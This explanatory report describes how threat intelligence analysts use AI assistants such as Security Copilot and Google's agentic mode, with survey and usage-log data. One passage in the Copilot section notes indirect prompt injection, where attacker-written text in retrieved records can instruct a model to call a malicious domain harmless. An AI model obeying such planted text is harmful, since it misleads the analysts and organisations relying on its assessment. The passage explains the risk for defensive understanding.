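# How threat intelligence analysts use and rely on language-model assistants

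## Threat intelligence work and the terms it uses

Cyber threat intelligence is assessed information about attackers, their methods and their aims. Analysts produce it to support decisions, which may be as small as blocking one domain or as large as buying another company. *What is cyber threat intelligence and how is it used?* (2024), an introduction to the field by the industry body CREST, lists the purposes of threat intelligence as predicting, preventing, detecting and responding to threats. Analysts mainly produce prose. *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025) polled 489 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a US training organisation, and found that 80% delivered their intelligence as reports.

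That makes the field an obvious market for assistants, meaning tools built on a language model that answer an analyst's requests in text, with or without access to other data. Microsoft Security Copilot and general chatbots both qualify. But a threat report requires both summarising and interpreting evidence, and an assistant that summarises well may still interpret evidence poorly.

### One intrusion, from request to feedback

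In an invented case, an employee of a freight company opens a PDF invoice that arrived by email. A script in the file starts PowerShell, a command tool that ships with Windows, and PowerShell fetches malware. The malware contacts a server that the attackers run and scans the company's internal network. It finds a database server with the Log4Shell flaw (a security hole in a widely used logging library), breaks in and copies out several gigabytes of customer records. The technical steps follow the worked example in *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026).

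The security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the company's systems for attacks and responds to them, isolates the infected machines within a day. The threat intelligence analyst's work begins when the head of security asks whether the attackers chose this company on purpose and whether they will come back. She has to decide whether to close the booking system for a weekend and rebuild it. Practitioners call such a question an intelligence requirement. In Brown and Sfakianakis's survey, 44% of organisations had a formal, documented process for requirements, and 35% improvised.

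Next, the analyst collects evidence. The SOC hands over the email, the server logs and a sandbox report, which records what the malware did when run on an isolated machine. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations, and 17 of them start from sandbox evidence. Information from outside the company comes from vendors' reports, commercial feeds, news and messages from other freight companies. At this stage the analyst mostly reads, and much of that reading is to decide what to discard. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work in the threat intelligence division of a large technology company, where analysts sort incoming articles, search for further sources and draft a report. One incident typically takes them several hours.

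Processing turns the collected material into items that other people can use. The analyst picks out indicators, which are technical traces of an attack, such as a domain, a network address or a file hash (a short string, computed from a file's contents, that identifies the file). A sandbox report lists thousands of events without marking the important ones. The address of the attackers' server is an indicator, but the hostname of the infected laptop, which looks similar in the report, only identifies the victim's machine. The log also contains the hash of PowerShell, and a recipient who blocked it would block a standard part of Windows. Thirteen of the 18 practitioners named noisy logs as a difficulty.

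The analyst also matches behaviour to techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains so that defenders can describe attacks in common terms. Running PowerShell is clearly T1059.001, but the break-in at the database server is harder to classify. Vasan and colleagues file it under T1190, which covers attacks on public-facing applications. Yet in their scenario, as in the freight company's, the malware found the server by scanning from inside the network, so T1210, which covers the exploitation of internal services after a first break-in, fits at least as well. A defender who follows the wrong label may search the wrong machines. When Chen and colleagues built a test set from real reports, experts could identify the indicators straightforwardly, but the techniques required manual review and expert judgement.

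During analysis, the analyst works out the answer to the request. Suppose the attackers' server sits in a range of addresses that two other freight companies reported in the spring, and all three companies received the same fake invoice. The analyst groups the three intrusions into an activity cluster, a set linked by shared evidence that analysts keep together before anyone has named who is behind it. Deepwatch, a security provider, gives its clusters neutral labels, made up of the letters TAC and a number, and uses them to follow similar activity across customers' incidents.

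Attribution is the further judgement of which group, organisation or state was behind an intrusion. A vendor's blog ties the freight company's malware to a known extortion gang, but the gang also rents the malware out, so the malware alone does not identify the attacker. *Cyber Threat Intel Report Template* uses three levels of attribution, borrowed from Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks*: tactical (the technical facts of an incident), operational (the campaign and the actor running it) and strategic (who is responsible and why it matters). Each level needs its own evidence. The freight company has plenty for the tactical level and very little for the strategic one. It may not need more, because three freight companies in one cluster already suggest that the attackers are choosing targets by industry, which answers most of what the head of security asked.

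The analyst can then write a fluent paragraph on the gang's history in minutes, and it will read equally well whether or not the gang had anything to do with the case. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the research literature, finds that most work in the area blurs this difference between drafting a report and producing verified intelligence.

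The head of security gets the full report. The sharing group gets a version without employee names and internal addresses, perhaps with a file in STIX, a standard machine-readable format for threat data. Converting the format is clerical work, but deciding what to cut takes judgement because the same detail may expose the victim and help the recipient. In a study by Vasan and colleagues, 17 of 18 practitioners named the exposure of sensitive information as a problem in sharing.

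Feedback should close the cycle by telling the analyst whether the report changed anything, but analysts often get none. SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), which announces the results of the following year's survey, reports that 49% of programmes gather no systematic feedback. The 91% in the title comes from a module that 67 security executives answered, and only 26% of them said that threat intelligence significantly influences their decisions.

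### How analysts state uncertainty

The analyst cannot prove that the attackers will return, so has to say how likely that is. Many teams take their terms for likelihood from the US government. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets standards for their analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of terms, both of which divide probability into the same seven bands.

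| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands differ in width, and "likely" covers 55% to 80%. No band reaches 0 or 100%. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but some adopt it. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit that serves state and local governments, sets out the same seven bands for its threat intelligence team in *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*.

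Likelihood is the chance of an event, and confidence reflects how strong the analyst's grounds for that estimate are, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the reasoning that connects them. One analyst might put the chance of a second attack at roughly even because the cluster's operators went back to half of their forty known victims. Another might give the same estimate because she has no evidence either way, and she should have less confidence in it. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. The freight company's report would read: "The intruders are likely to try again within three months. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because it rests on two earlier cases that other companies described and we could not examine."

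In practice the two measures are less independent than the rule implies. In a 2019 research note, which the government released in 2024, the US National Intelligence University (NIU) calls it nonsensical to judge an invasion almost certain but hold that judgement with low confidence, since thin evidence cannot justify near-certainty. NIU also points out that Directive 203 never defined the confidence levels and that agencies settled on different criteria.

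Organizations outside government also define confidence levels in their own ways. CIS bases its levels on the number, variety and reliability of sources. The security company Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which its researchers apply particularly to attribution, also considers the assumptions in the argument, the potential for deception and disagreement among other researchers. "Moderate confidence" therefore means something slightly different from one team to another. Both organizations warn that high confidence falls short of certainty.

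Attribution can also be misread. It concerns the past, where *Cyber Threat Intelligence Report Template* requires a confidence level but makes likelihood optional. A reader who sees "moderate confidence" alone can easily mistake it for a probability. Analysts also do not always use the official scale. A former US intelligence analyst, writing in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used it. This is one person's memory of government work, but it is a reason not to assume that every "likely" means 55–80%.

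### What a language model does when it answers

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, usually words or parts of words. For each piece, it computes how probable each possible continuation is, given the request and everything written so far. The software picks one, adds it and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a vast body of existing text well, and then adjust them further towards answers that people or automated checks rate highly. Those numbers hold a good deal of real knowledge about attackers but no list of sources, and the calculation runs the same way whether or not the training text contained the answer. When asked about a rare piece of malware, a model may produce a correctly formatted 64-character hash that matches no known file. Such a fluent but false statement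 is called a hallucination, and readers cannot detect it from the quality of the prose. A model may even write "we assess with moderate confidence" merely because threat reports so often contain the phrase.

Grounding reduces the problem by supplying the model with retrieved documents or data, so that its answer doesn't rest on training alone. Before the model writes, software searches a collection, such as the company's logs or a vendor's library of reports, and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model can then use facts that are private or newer than its training, and the analyst can check the answer against the retrieved material. But the search can miss the right document or return an outdated one, and the model can still add a claim that no document supports. When Vasan and colleagues gave three recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2) the evidence directly, the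 models still had trouble tying every claim to it.

### Threat intelligence analysts and SOC analysts

Much of the field research on security staff and language models took place in SOCs, where the work differs from threat intelligence. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a literature survey, describes how SOCs usually divide work into tiers. First-tier analysts sort incoming alerts and pass complex or severe incidents to a second tier for investigation. The most experienced analysts handle major incidents and hunt for intruders who triggered no alert. A SOC analyst has to decide whether an alert is a real attack and what to do about it, often immediately, and 79% of the centres in Crowley (2025), *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, run around the clock. A threat intelligence analyst has a question to answer by a deadline and produces a document that other people act on. A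 SOC analyst who misjudges an alert can often find out by examining the machine, but a threat intelligence analyst who makes a wrong attribution may never learn of the mistake.

The two jobs overlap. SOC analysts consult threat intelligence feeds when they assess an alert, and threat intelligence analysts depend on the SOC for evidence, as in the freight company example. Security operations was the most common use of threat intelligence in the survey that SANS Institute announced in 2026, at 71%. Job titles do not reliably separate the two jobs. Vasan and colleagues recruited from organisations with dedicated threat intelligence teams, and their participants included SOC analysts, security researchers and security engineers.

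A study of SOC staff is evidence about threat intelligence analysts only where their tasks overlap. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs: seven analysts, nine engineers, three red teamers (who attack their own organisation to find its weak points) and six managers or security chiefs. None had the title of threat intelligence analyst. What SOC staff say about using a model to summarise a threat report probably applies to threat intelligence analysts too, because both jobs include that task. Their experience of judging alerts under time pressure applies less well, and it provides little evidence about attribution, since a SOC can usually contain an attack without knowing who launched it.

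Threat intelligence teams are also small. Most formal ones have fewer than four full-time employees, according to a SANS Institute survey of 401 respondents conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Flare's *6 Key Findings from the SANS CTI Survey* (2026), a sponsor's summary, adds that 56% of organisations have a formal team and that nearly a quarter rely on one person or on shared duty. These figures may overstate the staffing at an ordinary company, because people who answer a threat intelligence survey tend to work where somebody cares about the subject. In the 2025 edition, 191 of the 489 respondents came from cybersecurity service providers.

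A team's size affects how it can use an assistant. CIS recommends exercises such as a structured debate in which colleagues defend opposing readings of the evidence. But at the freight company, the analyst who asks an assistant for a draft may be the only person available to correct and approve it.

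## How the deployed assistants produce an answer

The freight company's analyst has one good lead, the domain of the server that the malware contacted. She asks an assistant to summarise what is known about the domain and who uses it. The products that security companies sell first search threat databases and the customer's own records and then give the results to a model, whereas a plain chatbot would answer from its training, perhaps with a web search. The security product's answer therefore depends on which searches ran as well as on the model.

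Vendors' manuals and announcements are almost the only public account of how these products work. They describe the design but contain little about how analysts use the products.

### One request in Microsoft Security Copilot

Microsoft built Security Copilot for security staff in general. The product's application card, which sets out its intended uses and limitations, lists SOC analysts first among the intended users and doesn't list threat intelligence analysts, although it includes intelligence gathering as a use. Customers open Copilot in its own web portal or inside other Microsoft security products. At the Ignite conference in 2025, Microsoft began to promote it as part of Microsoft 365 E5, a licence that many large companies already hold. It isn't available in some US government clouds.

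A prompt can be ambiguous. Asking "Who uses it?" about a domain might mean the person who registered it, the group that attacks from it or the employees whose laptops contacted it. Each reading needs different data, and the software has to pick one if the analyst doesn't specify. Microsoft's guide to Copilot's threat intelligence features advises users to be specific and gives separate sample prompts for a domain's reputation, its resolutions (the network addresses that the name has pointed to) and related indicators. The model can also take in only a limited amount of text, so Copilot may cut an answer short when a long conversation exceeds the limit.

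Next, according to Microsoft's training course, a Copilot component called the orchestrator reads the prompt and builds a plan from the available tools. These come in plugins, which Microsoft defines as collections of related tools that give Copilot access to outside resources, such as a reputation lookup service. Microsoft's own threat intelligence plugin is the obvious choice for a prompt about a domain, but a customer may have added others. One from ThreatConnect, which sells software for managing threat intelligence, searches the indicators, groups and intelligence requirements that the customer's team has stored in that software.

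Adding plugins doesn't always help. Microsoft warns in its instructions for the Pure Signal Scout plugin that plugins with similar threat intelligence or domain data can conflict, and a prompt can then activate the wrong one. The analyst would get a correct account of what one database holds without learning that another had a better record. Someone may also have switched off the right plugin.

Copilot then runs the searches, which is the grounding step. For a domain, the threat intelligence plugin can return a reputation score, the registration (WHOIS) record, past addresses and security certificates. *New at Ignite* (Browning, 2024) announced ten more tools that link an indicator to Microsoft's articles and threat actor profiles. In its example, one indicator led to several network addresses, two articles and three profiles. An experienced analyst would look more closely at the three profiles.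 Three groups may have rented the same server at different times, or one profile may describe a tool rather than a group, but a two-sentence summary has little room to explain these possibilities.

Missing data is harder to notice than ambiguous data. Microsoft says customers see only the intelligence included with the products they have, and Copilot also limits results to what the person asking has permission to see. The answer "No articles mention this domain" can therefore mean either that Microsoft has published nothing about it or that the freight company's licence doesn't cover the article.

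The licensing changed in the summer of 2026. Much of the material was previously in a separate product, Defender Threat Intelligence. Browning (2025), in *MDTI is Converging into Microsoft Sentinel and Defender XDR*, announced that Microsoft would move it at no additional cost into two larger products, Defender, which detects and investigates attacks, and Sentinel, which collects and searches logs. A customer notice from Microsoft (2025) set a deadline of 1 August 2026 and required an active licence for one of the two products for access. Kocho's *Microsoft simplifies MDTI access in Defender XDR*, a post by a consultancy, says that the change removes the standalone licence. Appel, in *Microsoft Defender Threat Intelligence native Defender integration and API access*, lists the Intel Explorer and Intel Profiles pages among the parts that Microsoft retired. Analysts who used those pages to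 check Copilot's answers by hand now have to use Defender's Threat Analytics section.

Attackers wrote some of the text that the searches return. A registration record, phishing page or forum post can contain instructions to the model, such as to describe the domain as harmless, and the model may follow them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and Microsoft lists a classifier for it among Copilot's optional safeguards. The risk matters more in threat intelligence than in most office work because text written by attackers is part of the evidence.

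Copilot adds the retrieved material to the prompt and sends both to the language model. Microsoft identifies the models only as OpenAI models that it hosts on its Azure cloud, and says it doesn't train them on customers' data. The model can combine correct facts into a false claim. Suppose the domain pointed to a certain address in March, and an article from 2024 connects that address with the extortion gang. The model may write that the gang uses the domain, but the address may have changed hands between those dates. The application card warns of "unsupported conclusions", and this one would be difficult to spot because every retrieved fact in it is correct.

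Copilot can also make errors when it translates a follow-up question, such as whether any company laptop contacted the domain, into KQL, the language that Microsoft's products use to search logs. According to the card, users should check that the time range in the code matches the one they asked for. If a laptop made contact three weeks ago, a query that covers only the last seven days will find nothing, and the analyst could take the empty result to mean that no laptop contacted the domain.

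The model's text then goes through what Microsoft calls post-processing. According to Microsoft's product overview, Copilot may use plugins again at this stage to get more context, and it also runs safety, privacy and compliance checks. The session record shows that the output went through safety checks, which a hurried reader could mistake for a sign of accuracy. The content filters that Microsoft describes look for hate, violence, sexual material and self-harm, and they cannot establish whether the gang uses the domain. For harmful content, the filter runs in "annotation mode to support security-focused use cases", which seems to mean that it labels such material and lets it through. Analysts need this because they routinely read extortion notes and malicious scripts.

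Finally, the analyst gets the answer, with a process log directly under her prompt. According to Microsoft's *Navigate Security Copilot*, the log shows which plugin Copilot chose, and many answers link directly to the underlying data. So she can tell that the answer came from the threat intelligence plugin rather than, say, a public website. The log does not show why the summary draws on one article and not another.

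Microsoft's documentation also does not describe a confidence value for Copilot's answer, though the output may contain numbers that look like one. In a sample answer from DomainTools, a company that sells domain data through its own Copilot plugin, a domain has the reputation score "High risk (95/100)". This score rates how dangerous the domain is, not how reliable the surrounding summary is.

The log is also less useful to a second reader. When the analyst shares a session, colleagues see a static copy of the whole session, even if they don't normally have access to the data behind it. So a colleague who has to approve her report may read a claim but be unable to open the record it came from.

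### The same request in Google Threat Intelligence

Google launched its threat intelligence product in May 2024, using Gemini, its family of language models, to search and condense the company's threat data. Security Solutions Media's *Google Unveils New Threat Intelligence Offering* (2024) describes an early feature that used Gemini to analyse suspicious code and summarise the findings. Analysts still decided what to look up next. Google then added an agentic mode, which Google's *October 20th, 2025* (2025) announced as a public preview. Google's *February 2nd, 2026* (2026) announced that the mode was generally available. It requires an Enterprise or Enterprise Plus licence, the two most expensive kinds.

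If the freight analyst asked Google's product about the same domain, an orchestrator would again receive the request first. Google Cloud's *The Agentic Shift* explains that the orchestrator passes each task to a specialised agent, so a broad question goes to one agent and a suspicious file to another. The chosen agent writes a plan and starts calling tools. Google's *Agentic Platform*, the manual for this mode, says a box appears for every tool call and later holds the raw data the tool returned. The agent then writes a report with links to its sources, and a side panel separates the sources in Google's database from those on the open web.

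That separation matters because the sources differ in quality. Google's *Agentic User Guide* says the agent gives priority to curated intelligence, adds open-source material that Google has already filtered, and sometimes runs an ordinary Google search as well. According to Google Cloud's *Operationalizing Google Agentic Threat Intelligence*, the curated intelligence draws on the casework of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. An analyst can ask for only curated intelligence by including the word "curated" in her prompt. If she doesn't, the report may present a claim from a Mandiant investigator and a claim from a blog in adjacent sentences, in the same tone.

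Google says in its manual that a source backs every piece of information in the final answer, but it also warns that the AI may produce inaccurate information and asks users to double-check whatever is critical. Both statements can be true because a linked page may not support the sentence that cites it, so the analyst still has to check the page. The raw tool output makes checking easier than Copilot's log does because she can compare the registration record with the report's description of it. The agent's written-out thinking is weaker evidence because the model produced that text too.

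Earlier questions in a conversation can also influence the answer, so Google recommends starting a new conversation for each new topic. The manual says that Google deletes a conversation after 30 days without activity, while the user guide says it keeps the last ten. Under either rule, an analyst who may have to defend her judgement next year has reason to export the conversation now.

As with Microsoft, the licence affects the content of the answers. Gemini also answers threat intelligence questions in Google Security Operations, Google's product for SOCs. According to Google Cloud's *Answer Threat Intelligence questions with Gemini*, editions below Enterprise Plus lack full access to Mandiant and to VirusTotal, Google's large collection of files and links that people have submitted for scanning. Two analysts whose companies have different editions can therefore ask the same question about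 the same domain and get different answers, without either being able to see why.

The names in an answer also changed. According to Google's release notes, *August 12th, 2026* (2026), the company began to replace numbered labels for threat actors, such as APT44, with two-word names. The second word gives the actor's motivation, origin or type of activity. For example, RELIC stands for Russia, NEPTUNE for North Korea and COMET for cybercriminals. Unlike Deepwatch's TAC numbers, which don't commit an analyst to any judgement about the actor, a name that ends in RELIC attributes the actor to Russia. An analyst who copies the name into a report repeats that attribution, whether or not she has examined the evidence for it.

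### Google's dark-web filter

Analysts receive some intelligence without asking for it. Criminals trade stolen data and access to companies on hidden forums, and vendors have long sold tools that search these "dark web" posts for a customer's name. Google added its own version in March 2026. *Bringing dark web intelligence into the AI era* (Wood and Alldridge, 2026) explains that Gemini builds a profile of the customer and compares posts with it. The profile covers business operations, brands and important executives, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Unleashes Gemini AI to Scour Dark Web for Corporate Threats* (2026), and Google says the profile updates itself as the business changes.

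In Google's example, a criminal offers remote (VPN) access to the network of a large European retailer with $15 billion in annual revenue, along with logins for its payroll and logistics portals. The criminal doesn't name the retailer, so a keyword search finds nothing. Gemini matches the revenue, region and kinds of portal to a subsidiary of the customer and raises an alert.

Keyword tools also have the opposite fault of flagging irrelevant posts. Help Net Security's *Gemini picks up criminal activity buried in dark web noise* reports, citing Google's product manager, that many of them can't distinguish apple the fruit from Apple the company. A profile should help with both problems. But a match on revenue and region is an inference, and those details will often fit more than one company. If the post had described a mid-sized freight firm with an online booking system, it might have fitted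 all three victims in the analyst's cluster. Errors in the profile are harder to catch. If Gemini leaves out a subsidiary, nobody gets alerts about that subsidiary, and nothing on the screen shows the omission.

Wood and Alldridge report that in internal tests the product analysed millions of events a day with 98% accuracy. SecurityBrief noted that Google gave no further detail on the test conditions, and nobody outside the company seems to have published a test. The figure means little without those details. If 100 out of a million posts concerned a given customer, a filter that judged 98% of each kind correctly would find 98 of the 100 but also flag about 20,000 of the others, so fewer than one alert in 200 would be relevant. A filter that discarded every post would be 99.99% accurate but find none of the 100. Google presumably measured something more useful than overall accuracy, but it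 hasn't said what.

The comparison with older tools has the same weakness. Wood, the product manager, put the older tools' false-positive rate at 80% to 90%, and a LastPass threat intelligence director quoted in Google's announcement remembers more than 90%. Both seem to mean the share of alerts that were worthless, which is different from accuracy. To compare the products, a buyer would need that share for Google's alerts and the number of relevant posts Google's product missed. The published cases, presented in *Active Dark Web Monitoring with Google Threat Intelligence and Agentic TI* (Sanchez Martine, 2026), are also investigations by Google's own staff.

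### Connectors and plain chatbots

A company that holds threat data can reach people who use assistants without building its own, by publishing a connector that lets a general model search its database. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. ReversingLabs' *2026-05-07 Documentation Update* (2026) added instructions for an MCP server that connects AI assistants to Spectra Intelligence, the company's threat database. Microsoft has offered a public preview of an MCP server for Sentinel.

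With a connector, ReversingLabs supplies the records about the domain, and the general assistant decides which records to request, how to combine them and whether to cite them. Two assistants connected to the same database could therefore differ in whether they give the freight analyst links. The connector also sends her question outside her company, possibly to two others, and reveals which domain she is investigating.

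A plain chatbot can draw only on its training, what the analyst pastes in and, often, a web search. It may answer questions well about a gang that many public reports describe. The domain in this case is a few weeks old, so the training contains nothing about it, and its registration record and past addresses are in databases that the chatbot doesn't search. Developers may also set a general model to refuse some questions about malware, because attackers and defenders can ask them in the same words.

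The table compares these options with the two products above. It also includes an agent that writes threat briefings on a schedule, described in Microsoft's *Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent (standalone experience)*. The entries are based on the vendors' documentation, so a feature marked "none described" may still exist.

| Assistant | Data it reaches | Cites sources | Shows steps or a confidence value | Can act |
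|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Copilot (chat) | Microsoft's threat intelligence, the customer's alerts and logs, other vendors' plugins | Yes, often with links to the data | Process log; no confidence value described | Writes queries and reports; its agents can act after approval |
| Microsoft's briefing agent | Microsoft's threat intelligence, the customer's vulnerabilities and exposed systems | None described | Map of the steps taken; no confidence value described | Emails its briefing |
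| Google's agentic mode | Google's curated reports, filtered open sources, dark-web data, web search | Yes, with links and a panel of sources | Plan and raw tool output; no confidence value described | Scans files and links, creates collections, emails scheduled reports |
| General model with a connector | Whatever the connector opens, plus the model's training | Depends on the assistant | Depends on the assistant | Depends on the tools in the connector |
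| Plain chatbot | Training, pasted text, often a web search | Usually only for web results | Sometimes an outline of its reasoning | Not on the company's systems |

Any of these products can write "high confidence" if prompted to, but an analyst who copied the phrase into a report would be giving readers a confidence level that nobody had assessed.

### From answering questions to running investigations

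In a chat, the analyst chooses each step. For example, she asks about a domain and sees that it pointed to an IP address in March. She asks what else was hosted at that address, finds four thousand unrelated websites on a shared server, and drops the lead. By the end, she knows which leads were weak because she followed them herself.

Vendors have taken over that work in stages. Copilot's promptbooks run a fixed series of prompts, for instance to profile a threat actor, and anyone can read the series beforehand. Agents choose their steps as they run. Microsoft says its briefing agent "dynamically chooses the next step based on the outcome of the previous step" and decides as it goes which intelligence to include. The customer sets a few limits at the start, such as the region, the industry and how many days to look back. A short look-back period would have excluded the two spring intrusions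 that gave the freight analyst her cluster. An administrator also chooses whether the agent gets its own identity or works under an existing user account, which determines what data it can see.

cristinadagamah (2026), in *Security Copilot in Defender*, a post on a Microsoft blog for SOC staff, announced two further steps. A new chat in Defender starts analyses of its own during the conversation, for example of a particular device. The Security Analyst Agent goes further: it retrieves up to about 100 megabytes of security data, tries out hypotheses and returns a prioritised list of findings, each with its reasoning and evidence. The post says that such investigations can take people days or weeks and the agent minutes. It also claims that an agent for sorting phishing alerts identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone, but it doesn't say how Microsoft made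 the comparison or how many harmless messages the agent flagged. All of this concerns SOC work.

Google's agents have moved closer to the judgements that threat intelligence analysts make. According to Google's *July 21st, 2026* (2026), the agentic mode can open a suspicious link in an isolated browser and record what the page does. The sample prompt asks it to investigate one phishing link, find others from the same campaign by their JavaScript (the code that runs in a visitor's browser) and file them as a campaign collection, which amounts to building an activity cluster. Shared code is good evidence that the pages came from the same phishing kit, but criminals sell kits to one another, so different groups may use the same one. An analyst who matched the pages by hand would have to decide whether a shared kit was enough to link two intrusions, whereas an analyst using the agent may first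 see them already grouped under a single name.

Vendors let analysts see how an assistant reached its result. Microsoft's briefing agent has an activity map, its newer agents show decision graphs, and Google displays the plan and the raw output of each tool. These records show the steps the agent took, but they are much less help in identifying steps it could have taken, such as searching a second database or testing a rival explanation. Those omissions can decide an attribution. A colleague would ask about them first, and analysts can answer only by going back through the investigation themselves.

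Microsoft requires a user or administrator to approve what its agents do to a customer's systems, and Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* says that analysts keep control of critical, high-impact actions. These rules suit a SOC, where a serious mistake may be disconnecting a working server. They don't require anyone to approve the text of a report, which is where a threat intelligence team's serious mistakes more often occur.

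With scheduling, an assistant can produce and send an answer without an analyst's involvement. In August 2026 Google opened a public preview of Flows, which runs a saved prompt at set times and can email the result to a list of people. One of Google's examples is a summary of threats to an industry, sent directly to heads of security every morning. A team that wants an analyst to read the summary first has to set the flow to send it to the analyst instead.

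## How many teams use assistants, and for which tasks

The most useful counts of assistant use come from the SANS Institute, which surveys threat intelligence staff and SOC staff separately. Vendors' documentation describes what assistants can do, but not how many people use them. In Brown and Sfakianakis's 2025 survey, more than a third of organisations used AI in threat intelligence. In the 2026 edition, which had 401 respondents, the share was 45%. Respondents mainly used AI to summarise material and write reports. Most of the SOC staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed also valued it for these low-risk tasks.

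In the institute's 2026 survey of SOCs, a much higher share, 79%, used AI tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

### Why the survey figures differ

The 79% and the 45% measure different things. "AI tools" in a SOC can include much more than assistants. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) notes that SOCs used AI to detect threats and sort alerts before language models arrived. The threat intelligence survey covers one activity, so a company can count towards the 79% but not the 45%. At the freight company, for example, the SOC might have software that ranks alerts while the threat intelligence analyst still writes every report by hand.

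The 36% figure is a stricter measure, because a defined workflow implies at least that a team has agreed where in its work the tool belongs. If both SOC percentages have the same base, more than half of the SOCs with AI tools had not agreed on this, and individual analysts were presumably deciding for themselves when to use them.

Some of the rise from about a third to 45% is probably real growth, but some may come from a change in who answered. With random samples of this size, each figure would be uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of ten. But respondents chose to take part, and in 2025 about two in five worked for cybersecurity service providers. If half of the service providers used AI and a quarter of everyone else did, a sample with the 2025 mix would show 35%. If service providers made up 60% of the next sample, it would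 show 40%, even if no organisation had changed what it did. Security vendors, including Flare, also sponsor the threat intelligence survey. They and many respondents have a commercial interest in the subject, though nothing suggests that this altered the counts.

A larger problem is that a team can answer "yes" whether it runs every report through an assistant or one member tried a chatbot once. Researchers need usage logs to distinguish between these cases.

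### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

The fullest published log of analysts' queries comes from eSentire, a Canadian company that monitors other companies' networks. In 2023 it gave staff in its security operations centre (SOC) access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, through an internal web page that recorded each query. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied the log with the company. Between 18 May 2023 and 7 March 2024, 45 analysts sent 3,122 queries. Singh and colleagues removed 32 that GPT-4 could not meaningfully answer, and three researchers sorted the other 3,090 by task.

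| Task | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining, analysing or writing commands | 948 | 31% |
| Writing and editing text | 676 | 22% |
| Code, scripts and search patterns | 341 | 11% |
| Explaining tools and software | 163 | 5% |
| Greetings, thanks and questions about the model | 156 | 5% |
| Files and malware | 153 | 5% |
| Attacks, security and threat intelligence | 141 | 5% |
| Writing searches and processing data | 120 | 4% |
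| Network traffic | 92 | 3% |
| Access control and authentication | 92 | 3% |
| Everything else | 208 | 7% |

The freight company's case illustrates the largest group. The malicious script started PowerShell, and attackers often give PowerShell one very long command with parts of it encoded. An analyst who pastes the command into GPT-4 and asks what it does gets an overview, an explanation of each part and usually a remark about anything suspicious. She could work this out from manuals, but it would take longer. The most common phrasing in the whole log was "what does [x] do", with 311 queries.

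Analysts' requests for help with writing were just as simple. They pasted in an incident description and asked GPT-4 to improve it, shorten it, and then improve it again. Some of the text had little to do with security operations. A few of the longer conversations seem to have been about CVs or performance reviews, and 73 queries were about training material and interview questions.

Only 141 queries fell under attacks and threat intelligence, and in the most common kind, analysts asked GPT-4 to explain an attack. In another 21, which the table lists under everything else, analysts looked for documents or evidence. In 13 of these, they wanted reports or papers to support a point, which is risky with a model that has no web access because it may invent the titles.

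The category understates how much of the log is relevant to threat intelligence, because analysts in that field also read commands in sandbox reports and spend much of their time writing. Lochner and Keplinger (2024) analysed the same company's logs in *Collaborative Intelligence*. The third most frequent topic their software found was mainly requests for help writing or rephrasing threat reports.

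Their study is also a useful check on the shares. Lochner worked at eSentire, and Keplinger had been on its threat intelligence team. They classified 3,787 calls from 45 people in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 proposed a list of uses and assigned each call to one of them. It put 29% under command-line operations, close to the 31% that Singh and colleagues found by human coding. In the second, software grouped calls that had words in common. From this grouping, they conclude in the paper's abstract that efforts to understand complex strings of text made up about 40% of use. That percentage is based only on the 2,588 calls that the software placed in a larger group. The same 1,044 calls are 28% of all 3,787, which is closer to Singh and colleagues' 31%.

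Lochner and Keplinger describe ten months of data but give the period as October 2023 to February 2024, which is only five months. Their average of 14 calls a day fits a period of nine or ten months, so the stated dates are probably wrong.

Singh and colleagues also matched 93% of the queries to an entry in the NICE Framework, a US catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills in cybersecurity jobs. They take this as evidence that analysts used GPT-4 for real work. The evidence is weak because the catalogue includes effective communication, so a request to polish almost any email would match.

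The pilot's rules also affected what analysts could ask. GPT-4 had no connection to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and analysts could paste in public and non-sensitive company information but nothing confidential. An analyst can usually paste a command without revealing which customer it came from, and GPT-4 can explain it without looking anything up, but neither is true of a page of customer logs. Reading alerts and logs takes up much of a SOC analyst's day, yet only 34 of the 3,090 queries fell into that category. Analysts would probably ask a different mix of questions if the assistant could search the logs itself, as Security Copilot does.

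### Short exchanges and a few heavy users

Most exchanges were very short. Singh and colleagues report that 41% of queries stood alone and that the rest formed 532 conversations. Because each conversation contained at least two queries, single questions with one answer made up a larger share of exchanges, about seven in ten. Of the 532 conversations, 57% had two queries and another 18% had three. Two-query conversations took a median of two minutes.

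Analysts in these short conversations tended to stay with one task. The most common pair of consecutive requests was two questions about commands, and the second most common was two editing requests. In 3% of conversations, the analyst asked for an explanation of a command and then for a summary of it, presumably for a report.

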